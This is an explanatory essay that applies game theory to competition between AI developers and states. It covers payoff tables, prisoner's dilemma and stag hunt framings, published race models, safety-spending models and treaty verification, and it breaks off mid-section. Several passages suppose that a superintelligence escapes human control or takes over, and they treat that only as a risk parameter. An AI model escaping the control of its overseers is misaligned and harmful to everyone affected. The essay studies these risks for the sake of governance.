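# Game Theory of AI Competition and Cooperation, and the Breaking of Rules

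## What does it mean to describe AI development as a game?

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it in 1944. A game is a model of any situation involving such choices, so price wars and arms races count as well as chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of someone who must cross a river by one of three bridges, with falling rocks at one and cobras at another. A person crossing alone needs to know only the odds at each bridge. If an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, the best choice also depends on where the pursuer expects the person to cross, while the pursuer is trying to guess which bridge the person will choose.

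Companies that develop AI have to guess about one another in a similar way. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). One obstacle to such a slowdown is that each firm may reason that if it slows, a rival will press ahead, the economists Fudenberg and Koh write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They add that rivals with a shared interest in avoiding a bad outcome sometimes do restrain one another. Game theory is a way of working out under what assumptions to expect rivals to press ahead or show restraint.

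### Reading a payoff table

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, both want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thought in most tasks of economic or military importance. Each can hold back, which leaves time for safety work, or press ahead. Arriving first is worth 10 to a company and arriving second is worth 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one presses ahead, its chance rises to 75%. Pressing ahead also risks a disaster that would hurt everyone, so both companies lose 1 whenever either presses ahead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents this set-up with two countries instead of companies. The figures are only illustrations.

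When both companies hold back, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 2, so its expected payoff is 6. When both press ahead, the chances are the same, but the danger lowers each expected payoff by 1, to 5. A company that presses ahead alone expects three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2, less 1, which is 7. Its rival expects a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 2, less 1, which is 3.

| | Beta holds back | Beta presses ahead |
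|---|---|---|
| **Alpha holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Alpha presses ahead** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Alpha picks a row and Beta picks a column. The cell where they meet holds Alpha's result before the comma and Beta's after it.

Alpha and Beta are the *players*. The numbers are *payoffs*, which represent how much a player values each outcome. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. Here each company moves once, without knowing the other's move, so a strategy is one of the two moves.

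Comparing Alpha's payoffs within each column shows its best move. If Beta holds back, Alpha gets 7 by pressing ahead and 6 by holding back. If Beta presses ahead, Alpha gets 5 by pressing ahead and 3 by holding back. Pressing ahead is better either way, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, one that is best for a player whatever the others do. Beta's payoffs mirror Alpha's, so Beta presses ahead too.

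The cell where both press ahead is also the table's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one company alone switched to holding back, it would drop from 5 to 3. In every other cell, at least one company can gain by switching. When both hold back, for example, either company can go from 6 to 7 by pressing ahead.

Yet both companies would be better off with 6 each than with 5. A move from mutual haste to mutual restraint would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that harms nobody and helps someone. The companies cannot get there by deciding separately, because whichever slowed down first would lose by it and the other would have no reason to follow. Game theorists call a game with this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

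All of this assumes that the players are rational in a minimal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rational player as one that can rank the outcomes, work out which actions lead to them, and choose the action that serves it best given what the others do. A firm or a country can meet this definition, as a person can, but treating a company as one player is a simplification because its board, investors and safety researchers may rank the outcomes differently.

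### What the numbers stand for

In game theory, a payoff is supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including the welfare of strangers, so unselfish players can also face a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it badly mixed up to read the dilemma as a story about selfishness, as many people do. Its counterexample has two saints who want nothing for themselves. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give the most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and the least if each nominates her own. The saints are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each nominates her own city.

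Altruism does matter, but the payoffs have to include it before the analysis starts. Suppose that Alpha and Beta each counted half of the other's payoff as its own gain. Mutual restraint would then be worth 9 to each of them (6 plus half of 6), and pressing ahead alone would be worth 8.5 (7 plus half of 3), so neither company would want to break mutual restraint. These payoffs do not form a prisoner's dilemma, so altruism has not helped the players escape one. Fudenberg and Koh also treat altruism as part of the payoffs. They model firms that care only about profit, and note that restraint would be easier to support if the firms took any of society's losses into account.

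Only the order of the payoffs matters in the finished table. If 7, 6, 5 and 3 were replaced with 100, 12, 11 and minus 40, pressing ahead would still be dominant. But the relative sizes of the figures used to calculate those payoffs do matter, because the calculation weighted them by probabilities. It therefore makes a difference whether arriving first is worth five times as much as arriving second or only twice as much.

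Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so modellers have to assume them. Economists can sometimes infer payoffs by watching people play the same game until their behaviour settles, but a race to AGI doesn't repeat like this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. It bases this figure on expert surveys, in which median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of some catastrophic outcome, such as a permanent loss of human control. Someone else could defend 5% or 30% from the same surveys. The paper also points out that states act on the costs they perceive, which may be far from the real ones. The payoffs in an AI race game are therefore assumptions about what the players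 believe.

The conclusions can hang on such an assumption. Raise the loss from haste in the example from 1 to 3, and leave everything else alone:

| | Beta holds back | Beta presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Alpha presses ahead** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Pressing ahead no longer dominates, because Alpha now does better by matching Beta, whether Beta holds back (6 against 5) or presses ahead (3 against 1). The table has two Nash equilibria, one where both companies hold back and one where both press ahead, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one will occur. The change comes at a loss of 2, because pressing ahead alone adds 25 percentage points to a company's chance of a prize worth 8 more than second place. Two analysts who put the loss from the danger at 1 and 3 will therefore disagree about whether a mutual slowdown can hold, even if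 they agree on everything else.

### The choices a modeller makes

Besides the payoffs, a modeller has to decide who the players are, which moves they have, what they can observe, how often they choose, and what ends the game. Published models of the AI race differ on all of these. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, uses a game in which two companies choose in every round between safe development, which costs 1 and moves them one step forward, and unsafe development, which avoids that cost and moves them a step and a half. Whoever is further along at the end wins a prize of 100.

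| Model | Players | Moves | End of the game | Who suffers from a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | Baseline or accelerated development, once or in every round | AGI arrives | Both |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Race or pause, once | One state wins, or catastrophe | Both |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Any speed from a pause to full speed, at every moment | Disaster, if it comes | Both |
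| *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* | Two companies | Safe or unsafe, in every round | At random, after at least five rounds | The winner only |

The column of players leaves out much of the politics between governments and companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies and can always speed them up by taking resources away from safety. Fudenberg and Koh ask what firms would do without government intervention, though they think their results might carry over to the United States and China. Neither model includes a dispute between a government that wants speed and a company that wants to slow down. Limiting the game to two players is also a choice. Roussel and colleagues defend it by arguing that very few states have the computing power and the talent, while *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the safe-or-unsafe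 race to more than two companies.

The models also differ in who is harmed when things go wrong. In the safe-or-unsafe race, a company's unsafe choices increase its own risk of disaster, but it faces that risk only if it finishes first. A company that finishes behind keeps its earnings from the rounds however recklessly it played, so unsafe development endangers only the company that chooses it. In the other three models, a disaster harms both players, so a hasty company also endangers its rival.

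How a game ends can decide its result. Suppose Alpha and Beta played the game in the first table ten times and knew there would be ten rounds. In the last round, neither would have any future goodwill to protect, so both would press ahead. Nothing done in the ninth round could then change the tenth, so both would press ahead in the ninth too, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues note that this unravelling is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed and known, and that patient players can cooperate when it is not. A random ending avoids the problem. The safe-or-unsafe race has a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

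Game theorists call two moves simultaneous when neither player knows the other's move when choosing, even if the moves are months apart. Both tables above assume simultaneous moves. Suppose instead that Beta sees Alpha's move before choosing, and that Alpha cannot take it back. Beta now has four strategies instead of two, because a strategy is a complete plan and must cover both moves that Beta might see. Beta can always hold back, always press ahead, copy Alpha, or do the opposite of Alpha.

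With the payoffs in the second table, Beta's best plan is to copy Alpha. Alpha can work this out, so it holds back, because it gets 6 if both hold back and only 3 if both press ahead. The simultaneous version had two possible outcomes, but when Beta can see Alpha's choice before making its own, only mutual restraint remains. The same change makes no difference with the payoffs in the first table, because Beta presses ahead whatever it sees and Alpha, expecting that, presses ahead as well.

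So seeing a rival's move can decide the outcome or make no difference, depending on payoffs that nobody has measured. The example also favors cooperation by assuming that Alpha knows how Beta ranks the outcomes and that Beta sees Alpha's real move. But AI companies can keep their best systems private for a while. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay before such systems become visible makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

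A short description of an AI risk often fits several games, which leaves the modeller free to choose among them until the moves and stakes are specified, which largely settles the matter. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,612 entries from a public catalogue of AI risks and mark which of six standard two-by-two games could describe each one. The model classified 604 entries as involving real strategic interaction, and those fitted three games each on average. That average is probably on the high side, because the model had instructions to be inclusive. When scenarios were written out in full, with what each side stood to gain or lose, two people who independently sorted 30 of them agreed on the game in 26 cases.

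### Two questions

One use of these models is to study when competing developers can be expected to race, when they can hold back together, and how much the answers depend on the models' assumptions. Most of the literature on the AI race is about these questions.

The other question is what happens when a player does something that the modeller did not list. Alpha and Beta have only two moves each, but real companies and states might also try to merge, damage each other's data centres, or ask a government to bind them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the list of available moves as always open to revision, and names a faulty list as one likely explanation when behaviour does not settle into an equilibrium. That is sensible advice for the analyst, who can add moves to the table. It leaves open what the other players should do when an unlisted move has just surprised them,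 and whether a forbidden move belongs in the table at all.

The idea of an AI race predates the rivalry between today's AI companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of such a race, in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) put race dynamics on the research agenda of a new field. It did not include a formal model, but it defined a technology race as one in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains.

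## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

A common argument against slowing AI development is that if we don't build it, somebody worse will. On this view, each developer has to race whatever the others do, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. The argument implies that a company or state would want to keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped. Several writers disagree, and think each developer races mainly because it expects the others to. If so, an agreement to slow down would be much easier to maintain.

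### Five games from four payoffs

When two players can each hold back or race, each has four possible payoffs. Each player gets the *reward* (R) if both hold back and the *punishment* (P) if both race. If only one races, it gets the *temptation* (T) and the other gets the *sucker's payoff* (S). The order of these payoffs from best to worst determines which game it is.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best move | What it would mean for AI |
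|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race, whatever the rival does | Both race, though both would prefer a joint slowdown |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Do what the rival does | Both hold back if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Do the opposite of the rival | Each wants to race alone, but gives way to a rival that is sure to race |
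| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race, whatever the rival does | Both race, and neither wants a joint slowdown |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Hold back, whatever the rival does | Both hold back without any agreement |

In a stag hunt and in harmony, the middle two payoffs can trade places without changing anyone's best move.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think global competition over AI is more like a stag hunt than a race. In their analogy, catching the stag partly means avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

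Deadlock gets less attention, but it can turn into a dilemma when danger builds up. The safe-or-unsafe race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two unsafe companies do better in each round than two safe ones. Over the whole game, two companies that always play safe expect 59 each. Two that always play unsafe would expect 68 each without danger, and that figure shrinks in proportion to the chance of disaster. Once the chance passes about 13%, both would be better off playing safe, even though unsafe play still gives each company a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the other does.

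### What a head start is worth

The Alpha and Beta example was one case of a general model that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND, an American research organisation. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first drops from one half to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

The table gives the four payoffs, with figures for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

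| Payoff | Formula | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (neither accelerates) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| T (accelerating alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 |
| P (both accelerate) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 40 |
| S (the rival accelerates alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 |

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, where the first term is the value of a head start. In the example, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 80 more than second, so a head start is worth 20% of 80, or 16. If c is less than 16, a country facing a restrained rival does better by racing, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 16, it does better by holding back too, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If c is read as an expected loss, a 10% chance of losing 160 puts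 it exactly at the threshold of 16.

Subtracting S from P leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B). The c terms cancel because both countries bear c once the rival accelerates, so a country that also accelerates restores its even odds without increasing c. In this model, accelerating is therefore always the best response to a rival that accelerates, which rules out chicken and harmony. Deadlock would require a negative c, meaning that acceleration made everyone safer.

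All this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change their result if relaxed. Suppose the cost is 10 when one country accelerates but 30 when both do. P then drops from 50 to 30, below the 34 for holding back alone, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. With costs of 20 and 40, the game becomes harmony, because each country does better by holding back whatever the other does.

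Even in a stag hunt, a country will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will. When c is 20, holding back is better by 4 if the rival holds back (60 against 56) and worse by 16 if the rival races (24 against 40). The country therefore has to be at least 80% sure that its rival will hold back, because a four-in-five chance of gaining 4 balances a one-in-five chance of losing 16. In general, the confidence it needs is the value of a head start divided by c. The required confidence falls as haste becomes more dangerous, to 50% when c is 32 and 10% when c is 160.

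### How likely does doom have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, arrives at a similar dividing line from different assumptions. Two sides can each build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, or not build it. If neither builds it, nothing happens and both get 0. The side that gets there first either keeps control of its system and takes W from the other side, or loses control of it, which has probability p. Both sides then get D, the payoff for doom, which is a negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The four payoffs are:

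- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- P = pD, because the even chances of gaining W and losing W cancel out
- S = −(1 − p)W + pD

Building alone is worth it only if (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. This is true when p is below W/(W + |D|). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below this threshold and a stag hunt when p is above it.

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The essay treats this ratio as fairly conservative, since doom means the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Hunter Ash, whose post the essay answers, wrote that restraint would make sense only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%". Under the formula, that is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

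The formula has no term for how bad it is to lose the race, even though the fear of losing to China is central to the case for racing. The threshold compares building alone with both sides holding back, and a side can't lose in either case because its rival isn't building. The cost of losing affects only S and P, the payoffs when the rival builds.

How bad it is to lose still affects how much trust restraint requires. With a 20% chance of doom, W = 1 and D = −9, the game is a stag hunt. If the loser's payoff is −1, a side needs to be about 44% sure that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. If the loser's payoff is −5, it needs to be about 71% sure. Fear of losing to a rival therefore makes mutual restraint harder to reach, even though it doesn't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

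Making defeat milder can change the game when doom is unlikely. If losing does a side no harm, two sides that both race each have a positive expected payoff when the chance of doom is below about 5%. They would rather both race than both pause, which makes the game a deadlock. Between 5% and 10%, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The essay also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from appearing, so only the winner's system can cause doom. If the loser's system is just as likely to escape control, a side that builds in response to its rival adds a second danger. With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, holding back then becomes the better response even to a racing rival once p exceeds about 11%. Above that point the game is harmony, and it is a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%. If the loser's system is half as likely as the winner's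 to cause doom, the stag hunt extends to about 22%. The essay's author acknowledges in the comments that harmony matters more if the loser's system can also cause doom. Someone who thinks that any superintelligence would probably be fatal, whoever builds it, has no reason to build another, even if the other side is racing.

### Slowing down and stopping

Both models have a line between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but holding back means something different in each. In RAND's model, a country that holds back builds AGI more carefully. AGI still arrives, and one country still comes first. In the LessWrong model, holding back means that nobody builds superintelligence or benefits from it.

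Breaking a complete stop is much more tempting than breaking a slowdown, because the country that does so has the whole prize to itself instead of a somewhat better chance at a prize that was coming anyway. If we keep RAND's figures of 100 for first place and 20 for second, but holding back means that neither country builds anything and both get 0, then racing alone yields 100 − c and racing together yields 60 − c. The dividing line moves from 16 to 100. Below a cost of 60, the game is a deadlock, in which both countries prefer racing to a mutual stop.

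So a slowdown looks much easier to keep than a stop, but only if going slowly removes most of the danger. RAND's model assumes no expected loss from careful development. If careful development were dangerous too, only the extra danger from haste would count against the value of a head start. For example, someone might put the expected loss at 95 from careful development and 105 from hasty development. The difference of 10 is less than the head start's value of 16, so a treaty to slow down would face a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty to stop would be a stag hunt, because even a country that raced alone would expect a net loss of 5. Two people can therefore disagree about which game the race is because they disagree about whether caution helps.

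Roussel and colleagues use the word "pause" for something in between. In their model, states halt temporarily to make development as safe as possible, but one of them still wins. This makes the model closer to RAND's than to the LessWrong model, even though the paper's title includes the word "moratorium".

### Rivals who differ

In both the RAND and LessWrong models, the two sides have the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that Alpha puts the chance of doom at 20% and Beta puts it at 5%, while both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Alpha would keep an agreement if Beta did, but racing is dominant for Beta, and if Alpha knows this, Alpha races too. A two-player agreement can therefore fail even if only one player's estimate is below the threshold.

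The two don't have to disagree about the technology in general. In an essay for TIME, Katja Grace described the worry that if a safer lab pauses, the future may be in the hands of a more reckless one. A lab that thinks this way probably believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If each lab puts its own risk at 5% and the other's at 20%, each sees a prisoner's dilemma, although an outsider who put both risks at 20% would see a stag hunt.

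Public statements don't show which side of the threshold the leading companies are on. The LessWrong essay reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. The essay concludes that cooperation with China should be possible given these leaders' own beliefs, but this also requires an assumption about how much they want to win. One commenter points out that fast progress could decide whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost forever. A leader who valued winning that highly might have a threshold nearer 50% than 10%.

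Differences in strength also matter. Roussel and colleagues compare the harm of a catastrophe with the benefit of a safe win, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their winner-takes-all case, with two equal states and little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that both states race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it expects the other to, which is the stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

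Now suppose one state is ahead, with a 90% chance of winning if both pause. The laggard could raise its chance from 10% to about 33% by racing while the leader pauses. If a catastrophe is roughly 1 to 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does best by pausing and the laggard by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this *subversion*. The five games in the table don't include it, because the two players rank the outcomes differently. If a catastrophe is more than 3.7 times as bad, the laggard pauses too.

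These figures help reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are neck and neck, while an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. In the model, a close race makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but makes each state less willing to pause alone. A mutual pause can hold between equals once the loss from a catastrophe is 1.6 times the value of a safe win, but that ratio must reach 3.7 when one state is far ahead. A state with an equal rival will not pause alone until the ratio reaches 8.9, while a state with a strong lead will do so at about 1.

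If China is the laggard, its position complicates any deal with the United States. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Abraham and colleagues note that the two countries may also value first place differently, because the United States may care more about developing the most advanced models and China more about putting AI to wide use.

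Adding players makes trust harder. When c is 20 in RAND's model, a country needs to be 80% sure that its rival will hold back. As a rough illustration, suppose it is 90% sure of each rival independently, and a single racer spoils the agreement. It would then be 81% sure that two rivals would both hold back, which is just enough, but only 73% sure of three. Roussel and colleagues also expect a moratorium to be rational in a narrower range of conditions when there are more players. They add that states contain players with games of their own, such as a governing party that needs to win an election within four years.

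In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent strategic advantage. If second place is better than the models suppose, a head start matters less. Raising B from 20 to 60 in the RAND example lowers the dividing line from 16 to 8. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the cost at which equally matched states can sustain a mutual pause from 1.6 safe wins to 0.8. They also point out that a state that has lost might still build its own superintelligence, which would add to the danger after the race was supposedly over.

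Abraham and colleagues mention that speed may backfire if hasty development leads to minor accidents, public anger and delays. If this made the faster country less likely to come first, holding back would be the dominant strategy and the game would be a harmony game. Developers in the present race show no sign of believing that haste would hurt their chances.

### Temptation or fear?

The best-known argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a 2024 passage that the LessWrong essay quotes, he argued that governments that understood AGI well enough to worry about safety would also understand that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. He expected any arms control agreement to be extremely unstable because one side could too easily break out and reach superintelligence first. He also cited the record of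 climate treaties, which he thought should have been far easier than AI arms control.

Ash's version of the case rests on a difference between superintelligence and nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation then deters everyone from using them. In his account, a superintelligence acts as soon as it exists, so a country that kept its promise not to build one has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built one.

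Some writers also describe AI competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) applies the idea to military AI, where both countries would be safer if they held back, but each accelerates because it fears the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In this model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

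A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more. It concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gets the prize.

That conclusion follows if the other side is going to build superintelligence anyway and a second builder adds little danger. The risk then exists either way, and building adds a chance of winning. It doesn't follow if the other side is holding back, because a lone builder creates the risk and bears it along with everyone else. If building alone has a 50% chance of ending in doom, it is worthwhile only if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from doom. The commentary has shown that P is higher than S, but that is true of both the prisoner's dilemma and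 the stag hunt, which differ in whether T is higher than R.

Ash's argument about retaliation has the same limit. It gives a good reason to fear being the only one to hold back, but players in a stag hunt have that fear too. Aschenbrenner mentions both an incentive to race ahead and a fear that others will do so. Only the incentive would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the prize outweighing the danger to the winner.

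Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, has argued against that assumption for years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) argues that people who fear a machine that could destroy the world should at least consider preventing its construction, as well as trying to build a safer one first. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) argues that one of the racers can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) accepts that developers are going fast and say they are racing, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even selfishly.

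We can't tell from the developers' speed whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because both sides race in the prisoner's dilemma and also in the worse of the stag hunt's two equilibria. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. It would keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but stop in a stag hunt. No developer has been in that position.

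Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They grant the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous even for the state that leads. A rival that expected such a weapon would have reason to attack the data centres before it was ready. The weapon could be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. And a system that could overpower foreign armies would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home, which democratic institutions might not survive.

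They infer from this that the United States and China would each prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who make both assumptions, and the trust dilemma is most convincing if superintelligence arrives suddenly. The argument is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual advantages. In that case, a state might still gain from a lead without provoking an attack or losing control, and it could find itself in a prisoner's dilemma. The trust dilemma is therefore least convincing for the ordinary year-by-year competition to have better models.

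### Enforcement or assurance

A treaty serves a different purpose in each game. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, with c at 10, a country that is certain its rival will comply still gains 6 by cheating (66 against 60). Inspections alone don't help if the countries play only once, because a country that sees its rival complying still gains by cheating. The treaty has to impose a penalty greater than 6, or greater than 12 if only half of all cheating is detected. Repeated play can also create penalties, as Abraham and colleagues show in a version of their model played over time.

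In the stag hunt, a country that is sure its rival will cooperate has no reason to cheat. According to the LessWrong essay, a treaty would then not strictly need enforcement, and the hard part is verification and assurance. US Vice President JD Vance raised the same difficulty in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, saying he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. China's choice would be decisive for the American decision in a stag hunt but irrelevant to it in a prisoner's dilemma.

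How much assurance a state needs again depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue that even very imperfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their illustrative table, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

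Another example in the same paper requires much more confidence in the other side's restraint. In it, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance China will. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than a loss of control. Building therefore carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20%, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Few inspection systems could provide that much confidence, though almost any could provide the 11% needed in the previous example.

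Katzke and Futerman are also hopeful about inspection for practical reasons. Arms control often fails because monitoring close enough to reassure a rival also reveals military secrets. They expect this problem to defeat any treaty on AI in general, since civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. But a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and states could keep it separate from the computers that run their armed forces. They acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

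They also think that such a treaty would need little enforcement, partly because the prospect of war would deter cheats. But a threat of attack is a form of enforcement, whether or not it is in the treaty. It makes racing alone less attractive, which is one of their reasons for calling the situation a trust dilemma.

Most proposals don't rely on trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with verification to make up for the lack of trust. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on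 AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence. Salib argues that the United States must be prepared to use a threat to encourage a mutual deal.

A penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but each country still needs assurance that the other will comply. In the prisoner's dilemma with c at 10, fining a country 7 for racing while the other keeps the treaty lowers the value of racing alone from 66 to 59. Mutual restraint is worth 60, so the game becomes a stag hunt. But holding back is only 1 better than racing if the rival complies, and still 16 worse if the rival cheats, so each country would have to be 94% sure that the other will comply before it holds back. A fine of 22 would lower that threshold to 50%.

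## How does competition change how much developers spend on safety?

Each developer has a limited number of researchers, chips and months, and whatever it uses to make a system safe is usually unavailable for making the system more capable. Economists and others have therefore built models in which a developer can choose any balance between full speed and full safety. In most of these models, competition shifts the balance towards speed. The models differ on whether having more than two competitors makes things worse, and on whether it helps for developers to know how far along their rivals are.

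### How much safety can a team afford?

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

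A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if its enmity is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s, the probability that the winner's AI works, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But the team also adds one percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss balance when s is 50%. Both teams therefore choose a safety level of 50%, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

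With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), or full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. Extra teams increase the danger because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from its own carelessness. Five teams would choose a safety level of only 20%. Lower enmity reduces the danger because there is less to gain from beating the others. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would choose full safety. A higher µ also helps, because cutting safety then makes up for a smaller gap in capability.

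The two teams in the example take more risks if each knows its own capability but not its rival's. Each then chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so even the most capable team possible chooses only 50%. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the average risk of disaster is 67%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 50%. The runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 30%, and would want to because it regards the leader's success as no better than a disaster. To remove that incentive, the leader has to cut its own safety to 20%. With an enmity of 0.5, it would only have to cut to 40%. A leader that is far ahead can therefore keep its safety high, but two teams that know they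 are nearly equal cut theirs almost to zero.

The table gives the risk of disaster that follows from the model's formulas in four cases.

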